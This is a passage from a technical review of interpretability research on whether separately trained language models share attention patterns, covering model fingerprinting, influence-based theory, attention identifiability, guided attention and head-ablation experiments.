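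Maiorca and colleagues also tested whether a small model's attention can help a larger one save memory. A causal model stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens, and deleting some of them saves space but can lower accuracy. They used attention from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to adjust which vectors five larger models kept. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, this raised the score in 13 of 15 settings. Llama 3.1 8B went from 66.3 to 72.3 when it kept a sixteenth of its stored vectors. On LongBench, another set of long-text tasks, the score rose in only one of eight settings and fell in six. They also fitted a separate mapping from the small model to each large one, so the gains on RULER don't come from the shared ranking alone.

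### How the heads differ

The per-head values were very stable within a model. When Maiorca and colleagues calculated them on two halves of the documents, the correlation was 0.99. Across the ten depth bands, models that shared an architecture but not a family had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.37 for models with different architectures.

The low correlation of 0.37 isn't good evidence that heads in different architectures have different attention patterns. Every token's weights sum to one, so without the factor w each head would have a total of 1 whatever its pattern, and all differences between heads' totals come from w. A head has a low total if its value vectors are short, or if it puts most of its attention on a token with a short one, such as a sink. The correlation therefore depends heavily on how the size of these vectors changes with depth. The measurement is also approximate,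 because the stored data contained only the vectors' average size for each layer.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnDiff*, use differences between models to identify where a model came from. Someone may take an open model, train it further and release it under a new name, and the method is meant to detect this from its attention:

1. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "never" and "always" in a sentence about whether parallel lines intersect.
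2. For each head, they subtract the attention pattern on the first prompt from the pattern on the second, which gives a matrix ΔA.
3. They keep the three largest singular values of ΔA, which measure how strongly attention changes along its main directions.
4. They collect these values from all heads on 60 prompt pairs and use CKA to compare the result with that of another model.

The method discards most information about tokens. If a head moves 0.3 of one token's attention from "New" to "York", ΔA contains −0.3 and +0.3 in one row, and its only nonzero singular value is 0.42. Moving the same amount between any other pair of tokens gives the same value. Two models could therefore have similar per-token marginal attention but very different AttnDiff fingerprints.

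Zhang and colleagues report similarities above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones. CodeLlama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, still scored 0.989 against Llama 2. Without the subtraction in step 2, it scored only 0.51 and unrelated models scored about 0.4. So some of the similarity between unrelated models seems to come from features that stay the same when one word changes, such as attention sinks or the length of the prompt.

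The separation was less clean in their larger test, which covered 36 models derived from Llama 2 7B and 33 unrelated ones. With a cut-off of 0.25, the method found all 36 derivatives, but its precision of 0.818 implies that it also flagged eight unrelated models. With a cut-off of 0.90, it flagged no unrelated models but missed eight derivatives. A random derivative scored higher than a random unrelated model 98.8% of the time. REEF, a method based on representations, reached 98.7%, so a model's representations reveal its origin about as well as its attention does.

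All the derivatives inherited weights from Llama 2, whereas the unrelated models came from other families. The test therefore can't show whether Llama 2 retrained from a new seed would count as related. If it would not, a low AttnDiff score would not be evidence of a different objective or architecture.

### The link to prediction

Maiorca and colleagues explain the agreement about tokens with the input–output Jacobian, which describes how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its input. If raising one number in the input vector for "New" by 0.01 raises the logit for "city" at a later position by 0.03, the corresponding entry of the Jacobian is 3.

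The entries for one input token j and one output position i form a block, J(i, j). The token's marginal influence is its share of the size of all blocks:

I(j) = Σᵢ ‖J(i, j)‖ / Σᵢ,ₖ ‖J(i, k)‖

where k runs over all input tokens and ‖·‖ measures the size of a matrix, as in the formula for CKA.

In a single attention layer, a head adds a vector from token j to position i, scaled by the attention weight. If the weights did not depend on the input, doubling a weight would double token j's contribution through that head, so attention and influence should be related. The relationship is only approximate because changing the input also changes the weights, heads can cancel each other out, and information can pass through several layers.

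In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average correlation between per-token marginal attention and marginal influence was 0.635 over 85 documents, compared with 0.534 without the factor w. The correlation was lowest on records of the European Parliament, which contain a lot of text in languages other than English.

Maiorca and colleagues then prove that two models with similar predictions must have similar marginal influence. The theorem requires their logits to differ by no more than δ on the text itself, and also when one token's vector moves a short distance in any direction. It makes three further assumptions:

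- **Smoothness.** Moving a token's vector by a distance r changes each block of the Jacobian by at most Mr, where M is a constant.
- **Dependence on the last token.** Every prediction depends, by at least some minimum amount, on the last token available to it.
- **Decay with distance.** The influence of earlier tokens falls towards zero as the distance grows.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose a token's vector moves by r. Each model's logits change by r times its Jacobian in that direction, with an error of at most Mr²/2. The two models' logits are within δ of each other before and after the move, so these changes can differ by at most 2δ. In any direction, their Jacobians therefore differ by at most

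2δ/r + Mr

Decreasing r raises the first term but lowers the second. The r that minimizes their sum gives a limit of 2√(2Mδ), provided the theorem's conditions cover moves of that size. With M = 1 and δ = 0.02, the limit is 0.4. Making the predictions a hundred times closer lowers the limit only tenfold, to 0.04. Under the other two assumptions, this limit on single blocks also gives a limit on the difference between the tokens' shares of influence.

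The theorem explains why agreement is plausible, but it gives no useful estimate of how strong the agreement should be. In the models tested, between a fifth and a third of the influence came from more than 512 tokens back, so influence decays slowly and the theorem's limit is loose. The theorem also assumes that both models receive the same input vectors and produce logits for the same vocabulary, but real models learn their own input vectors, and many use different tokenizers.

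Maiorca and colleagues tested the prediction on 26 pairs of models that share a tokenizer. Pairs whose predictions differed more had less similar marginal influence, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Attention followed the same trend, but only among models with the same tokenizer. The two models in each pair came from the same family, which was Pythia for 15 pairs and Qwen2.5 for 10. Models that predict similarly may also be closer in size, which could explain part of the trend.

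Similar influence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 16 models from six families, the correlation between two models was 0.63 for an approximate measure of influence and 0.77 for unweighted attention. If two models' attention were related only through their influence, the expected correlation for attention would be about 0.635 × 0.63 × 0.635 = 0.25. Even with identical influence, it would be only 0.40. These figures come from different estimators and are lowered by measurement noise, so the true link could be much stronger. But other causes may also contribute, such as similar responses to particular tokens, which would also fit the results on random text.

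### Models without softmax attention

The Mamba and RWKV language models predict the next token without the softmax attention used in transformers. They have no attention heads to compare, but their marginal influence can still be calculated. Maiorca and colleagues calculated it for four Mamba models and two RWKV models, then compared the results with the consensus attention pattern across transformers. The correlation was between 0.42 and 0.47 for the Mamba models and 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the only transformer they tested the same way. The RWKV models also matched the consensus far better than position alone would explain.

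These models were therefore sensitive to many of the tokens that receive attention in transformers. This suggests the shared signal comes at least partly from the text and the task of predicting it, since Mamba has no softmax attention. The evidence is limited to six models and 100 documents, some of them generated, and the consensus included Qwen's own attention.

Whether these models are attention-free also depends on how attention is defined. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) rewrites Mamba's main operation as a form of attention. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024) extend this to the rest of the Mamba layer and to RWKV in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*. They write each layer as y = αx, where x contains the token vectors and α is a matrix that mixes them. As in a transformer, α depends on the text, but in Mamba its entries can be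 negative and don't have to sum to one.

The result for Mamba shows that the agreement doesn't require softmax attention, but it might still require some way of mixing tokens that depends on their content. Adding up the entries of α for each token would compare Mamba with transformers more directly than marginal influence does.

### Other objectives and languages

All 67 models predict the next token, so the survey can't show whether masked language modelling or replaced-token detection leads to the same per-token attention. The theorem doesn't settle this either, because it compares next-token logits, which models trained on those objectives don't produce. But the definition of marginal attention works equally well for bidirectional models, so researchers could apply it to BERT and ELECTRA.

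Liang and colleagues come closest to such a test. They trained an image classifier to recognise texts from attention maps averaged over all heads and layers. When they trained it on maps from BERT and RoBERTa, it identified the right text from ELECTRA-base's map 95.2% of the time. This suggests that masked language modelling and replaced-token detection produce similar overall attention, assuming the ELECTRA model was the discriminator, as is usual. But the classifier only had to tell texts apart, which it could have done from the positions of delimiters and punctuation. Liang and colleagues also scored masked and causal models separately, so they provide no comparable figure across those two groups.

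The survey also offers little evidence about different languages. Most of its text is in English. It includes multilingual models such as BLOOM and Aya Expanse, but every comparison uses the same document for both models. The correlation of 0.900 between Pythia reruns couldn't serve as the ceiling for separately trained English and Finnish models, because it applies only when both models read the same text.

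## What shared patterns reveal about the role of attention

Models that attend to the same tokens may still use that attention differently, because two heads can produce different outputs from the same attention pattern. Heads can also produce the same output from different patterns, so the evidence about what heads do comes mainly from experiments that change or remove them.

### Different patterns, same output

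Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Its output is 2 with weights of 0, 1 and 0, and also with weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The two sets of weights have a cosine similarity of 0, the lowest possible for attention weights, yet the rest of the network receives the same number. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0, but weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 also give 2, as do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

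Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that real heads have this freedom whenever the text is long enough. Let tⱼ be the vector that a head would pass on if it attended only to token j, and let cⱼ be a change in that token's weight. The new weights give the same output and still sum to one if

Σⱼ cⱼtⱼ = 0 and Σⱼ cⱼ = 0

The vectors tⱼ span at most d dimensions, where d is the length of the head's value vectors. This gives at most d + 1 independent equations for n unknowns, with one unknown per token. If n is larger than d + 1, the solutions form a space of at least n − d − 1 dimensions. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive. In BERT, d is 64, which leaves at least 63 independent ways to change each token's weights on a 128-token passage. The three-token example has one such way, which adds the same weight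 to each outer token and takes twice that amount from the middle one.

How much a head's attention weights can change without much effect on its output depends on the pattern. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, much of that weight can move to other tokens only if some weighted average of their vectors is close to that token's vector. The weights of a previous-token head are therefore probably less arbitrary than those of a head that spreads its attention over a whole passage.

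Brunner and colleagues subtract the arbitrary part of the weights, which has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In the example, both patterns have effective weights of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These don't sum to one, and the third token gets the most even though the first pattern gave it no weight. Effective attention can show that two patterns are equivalent, but it no longer shows where the head attended. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights sum to one, which in this example gives each token a third.

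In BERT, effective and ordinary attention were identical on texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. The peak of attention on [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared when measured with effective attention. We would expect this if [SEP] contributes very little to the heads' output, because a token that contributes a zero vector always has an effective weight of zero.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) sets a stricter test, in which alternative attention weights count only if the head's queries and keys could produce them. This test is more relevant to convergence because a trained head uses the same query and key matrices on every text, and attention weights that are equivalent on one sentence will usually not be equivalent on the next.

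### Same pattern, different contributions

An attention weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09 to a head's output, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. The token with a ninth of the attention contributes more than five times as much. If a head in another model had an identical attention pattern but the two vector lengths were swapped, the contributions would be 4.5 and 0.01.

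In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured these contributions in BERT, using nearly the same Wikipedia passages as Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues. They multiplied the attention weight on each token by the length of the vector the head would pass on from that token. Maiorca and colleagues' factor w uses the same idea.

| Tokens | Rank correlation between attention weight and vector length |
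| --- | --- |
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

When a head attends strongly to [SEP], the vector it reads there tends to be short, so the contribution stays small. This supports the suggestion that attending to [SEP] lets a head do nothing. For ordinary words, vector length is almost unrelated to attention weight, so the weights are a better guide to contributions than they are for delimiters. They are still imperfect because vector lengths vary, typically by about 22% around a head's average across all tokens. In one second-layer head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

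Frequent words also contribute less in BERT because their vectors are shorter, not because they receive less attention. Rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with vector length but almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). Another model could discount "is" and "a" by giving them less attention instead. Its attention pattern would differ from BERT's even if the contributions were the same.

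The lengths of the contributions aren't enough to determine what a head does either, because they ignore direction. Two contributions of length 1.5 add up to a length of 3 if they point the same way, but cancel out if they point in opposite directions.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

These problems are part of a wider dispute about whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that they generally can't, partly because very different weights can lead to nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that weights constructed by hand for one example are not a fair alternative, since the model learnt its attention together with its other parts. They also argued that the answer depends on what one expects of an explanation.

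Brunner and colleagues cite both papers and side more with the first, warning that attention-based explanations may be unwarranted if the weights aren't identifiable. The stricter definition of identifiability is closer to the second paper, because it excludes weights that the head could not have produced.

If attention is non-identifiable, so that many patterns would give a head the same output, the head's function alone doesn't force separately trained models to learn the same pattern. Yet such models do share previous-token heads, and broadly the same tokens receive attention in each. Something else must favour these patterns, such as the architecture, the statistics of text or the way training proceeds. Shared patterns are therefore evidence of what models tend to learn, but they don't prove that a head needs a particular pattern to produce its output.

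### Pushing heads towards fixed patterns

One way to test whether a pattern is useful is to impose it. In *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, Deshpande and Narasimhan did this as well as the transfer experiments with Chinese and French models. They gave selected heads a target pattern P and penalised the distance between it and the head's actual pattern H:

L_attn(H, P) = Σᵢⱼ (Hᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ)²

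The model then minimises

L = L_MLM + α Σ L_attn

where the sum covers all guided heads. The factor α falls steadily to zero, so the end of training is ordinary masked language modelling. If the target is the first token, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the five words of "New York is a city" has a penalty of 4. A head that always attends to "New" has none.

The main experiments used the RoBERTa design and guided half of the heads in each layer. With 12 heads per layer, one had to attend to the next token, one to the previous token and four to the first token. The table gives the masked-word loss on held-out text without and with guidance.

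| Training language | Tokens | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 2.1 billion | 2.41 / 2.43 | 2.47 / 2.29 | 7.28 / 2.46 |
| Filipino | 36 million | 3.22 / 0.99 | 5.06 / 0.97 | 5.05 / 0.82 |
| Oromo | 4.6 million | 4.06 / 3.93 | 6.74 / 3.88 | 6.93 / 3.92 |

Guidance lowered the loss in eight of the nine settings, but in five of them the unguided model never converged. These were the 12- and 16-layer models for Filipino and Oromo and the 16-layer model for English. The largest gains therefore show that guidance gets training started, but not that it produces a better final model. The unguided models were also very sensitive to the learning rate, and training stopped after at most four days. Where the guided and unguided English models both converged, guidance changed scores on language-understanding tasks by no more than 1.3 points.

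The same patterns helped in three languages, so their benefit doesn't seem to depend on the details of English. Some helped more than others. Deshpande and Narasimhan left out one kind of pattern at a time and measured the loss after 100,000 steps. Omitting the next-token and previous-token patterns raised the loss from 2.99 to 7.74, while omitting the first-token pattern raised it only to 3.02. Omitting the delimiter pattern made no difference, so although attention to delimiters is common in trained models, this test provides no evidence that it helps them learn.

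The evidence for replaced-token detection is more limited. Guidance lowered the discriminator's training loss from 0.27 to 0.10 after two passes through a collection of books. Deshpande and Narasimhan report no results on new text or other tasks for this model. Their generator also chose replacement tokens without using the context, which makes these tokens easier to spot than those in the original ELECTRA.

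**Good models without a coreference head.** Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues found a BERT head that often attends from a mention, such as a pronoun, to an earlier mention of the same person or thing. Deshpande and Narasimhan looked for such a head in their own 12-layer English models.

| Heads guided | Masked-word loss | Best head, real text | Best head, artificial sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
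| None | 2.47 | 68% | 87% |
| Half | 2.29 | 28% | 84% |
| All | 2.31 | 21% | 0% |

The fully guided model predicted masked words better than the unguided one, even though none of its heads could reliably find earlier mentions. The half-guided model is less clear, since its best head still did well on the artificial sentences. The test covers only single heads, so the model may also track mentions in some other way, such as by combining several heads.

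A model whose heads all followed fixed patterns would still combine information from neighbouring words with a summary of the whole text. The first token has no predecessor, so the previous-token pattern makes it attend evenly to the whole text. Heads in the next layer that attend to the first token can then pass this average to every position.

### Fixed patterns in translation and head pruning

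Translation models can work with attention patterns that aren't learnt. Deshpande and Narasimhan describe a study by Raganato et al. (2020) that fixed all but one head in each encoder layer with little loss of quality. You et al. (2020) replaced learnt patterns with fixed bell curves centred on nearby words. In Deshpande and Narasimhan's English–German tests, this design lowered BLEU from 24.5 to 24.4 on one dataset and from 26.2 to 25.5 on another. These models still learnt the attention from the translation to the source sentence, so they could choose source words by their content.

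Attention guidance worked less well here. It matched the fixed patterns on the first dataset but scored only 23.3 on the second, although its loss on held-out text was slightly lower than the ordinary model's. First-token patterns, which made up most of the guided heads in the masked models, seemed to harm translation. This hints that a pattern's usefulness depends on the training objective.

Kovaleva et al. and Michel et al. found that removing heads from trained models often had little effect on performance, and Kim et al.'s translation model could lose about 30% of its heads. Because other heads can compensate for a removed one, some researchers remove whole groups at once.

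### The same pattern in three models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether heads with the same pattern do the same job in different models. The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, whose training Xu had also followed. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. All three had to complete four kinds of text:

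- **Names:** sentences like the earlier one about Susan and Mary, where the answer is "Mary".
- **Years:** "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the answer is any number above 32.
- **Sequences:** five consecutive days, months or numbers, where the answer is the next one.
- **Cities:** "Mary lives in Paris. Susan lives in Rome. Mary lives in", where the answer is "Paris".

For each task, Xu selected heads with a relevant attention pattern and replaced each head's output with its average over all prompts. For the task-specific groups, Xu compared the result with those from ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the results on names in percentage points.

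| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with all heads | 90.4 | 87.8 | 58.6 |
| Without previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Without induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Without name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Without S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models have name movers in the sense that some heads attend from the final word to "Mary". Pythia has the most selective one, which gives "Mary" about 20 times as much attention as "Susan". Yet Pythia did slightly better without its name movers, while the other two models did worse. Someone comparing only attention patterns would have concluded that this part of the mechanism is the same in all three.

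When Xu removed the name movers and S-inhibition heads from Pythia together, accuracy fell by 53 points, twice the 26-point sum of their separate effects. The name movers may therefore matter only when the S-inhibition heads are missing. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but reduced the lead of "Mary" over "Susan" from 3.95 to 0.95 logits, so whether a role survives can depend on the measure used.

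Xu also reports that a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters can't do the task, preferring the correct name only 57% of the time. *The Same But Different* found 99.5% for GPT-2-small. Xu's related work uses a reproduction of GPT-2 trained on other text, which might explain the difference.

The next table shows which group mattered most for each task. "Task heads" are the heads that attend to the most relevant token in that task.

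| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | Previous-token (−82) | S-inhibition (−32) | Name movers (−18) |
| Years | Task heads (−69) | None | Previous-token (−6) |
| Sequences | Task heads (−38) | Task heads (−81) | Previous-token (−58) |
| Cities | Task heads, without sinks (−16) | Previous-token (−32) | Previous-token (−38) |

Xu concludes that no two of these twelve cases share the same main group at a similar effect size. But on the cities task, previous-token heads were the main group in both OLMo and OLMoE, and their effects differed by only six points. The large drop for OLMo on sequences is also less specific to the removed heads than it looks, because all five were in the first layer, where removing five random heads lowered accuracy by 58 points on average.

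Each model was trained only once, so the differences may not be due to data or architecture. In a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. In one run, the four heads that Xu identified for this task were all in the first layer. Removing them lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect. In the other five runs, the identified heads were in the last three of the eight layers. Changing the seed can therefore move a role to a very different depth. It is unknown whether a new seed can also change which type of head the larger models rely on.

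### Roles that survive removal

**Previous-token heads** have the broadest support. They were the most important group in five of Xu's twelve cases, and neighbour patterns mattered most in the guidance experiment. Previous-token heads also make induction possible. One can mark "York" as coming after "New", and an induction head can search for that mark when "New" appears again. When Xu removed the previous-token heads, all three models almost completely lost the ability to continue repeated sequences.

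The size of these effects is uncertain. Previous-token heads are common in early layers, where removing almost any heads can do damage, and Xu's comparison with ten random sets doesn't cover them. In the test on repeated sequences, the scores for random removal are identical to those for the induction heads, which suggests that Xu didn't draw new sets for this larger group. The same heads can also hinder a model, since OLMoE did much better on names without them.

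A more exact test shows that the attention pattern itself matters in **induction heads**. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) examines how models learn a task from examples in the prompt, such as sorting pairs of words into categories. The study blocked only the connections that make up the induction pattern. In InternLM2-20B, a causal model, this lowered performance almost as much as removing the heads completely, with results within 4.1%.

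Xu's evidence from smaller models supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Removing three or four induction heads almost eliminated success on repeated random tokens in all three models, but OLMo had continued only 1% of the 2,000 sequences correctly before the removal. In OLMoE, removing random heads caused most of the same damage, though on ordinary web text removing induction heads had 7.5 times the effect of removing random ones.

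Heads that attend mainly to the first token have no single role. On the cities task, Xu selected five Pythia heads that attend to the cities, although four of them attend mainly to the first token. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, so together they had been lowering accuracy. In OLMo, all five selected heads attend mainly to the first token, but removing them one at a time showed that three helped, one hindered and one had almost no effect.

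Some heads of this kind may be indispensable. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed heads from three Llama and three Qwen models. In all the Llama models and two of the Qwen models, they found what they call universal heads, whose removal harms several unrelated abilities. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of them.

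| Head removed | Maths | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second layer, head 29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first layer, head 31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, first layer, head 3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, first layer, head 27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

Head 31 of Llama's first layer attends almost entirely to the token that marks the start of the text. Bair and colleagues suggest that this head might help later heads form attention sinks, but they haven't tested this. The Qwen heads barely affect results on the general tests, so "universal" describes them only loosely. Removing a head by setting its output to zero can push a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Without head 29, Llama often repeated a sentence or gave the same program for every question.

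The three universal heads in Llama 3.1 8B have the same layer and head numbers as three of the four in Llama 3.2 1B. If the smaller model's four universal heads were placed at random in the first two layers, they would include all three of these positions about once in 10,000 cases. Since head numbers don't correspond across separate training runs, the match suggests that the smaller model inherited weights from the larger one or from a common source. The Llama models therefore shouldn't count as three independent cases of convergence.

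There is weaker evidence that models need their heads for grammar and reference. The guided models did well without a good coreference head, and Timkey and Linzen's intervention on GPT-2's subject heads only weakened its preference for the true subject. These results show that finding a head with a grammatical pattern is not enough to conclude that the model depends on it, though such heads may still be useful in the models that have them.

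The removal tests were run on Pythia, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, which are all causal models. For masked language modelling, the best evidence that a role matters comes from the guidance experiment, and for replaced-token detection there is little evidence beyond a lower training loss. Neither BERT nor ELECTRA continues a text, so repeating Xu's tests on them would require different tasks. Masking the answer in each sentence would work for BERT.

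Researchers can also identify heads by what they do and then compare their attention patterns. Bair and colleagues removed random sets of heads and used regression to estimate how much each head contributes to a task. Removing the five most important heads for maths lowered accuracy on school-level problems by 23 to 61 points across the six models, but lowered general scores by at most 1.3 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, two heads accounted for most of the drop. Earlier work had found that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. The regression treats the heads' effects as additive, so it could miss heads that compensate for each other, as the two groups in Pythia may do. Bair and colleagues didn't compare the attention patterns of the maths heads in Llama and Qwen. If Qwen's most important heads also attend to the two numbers, that would be evidence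 of convergence in both pattern and function.
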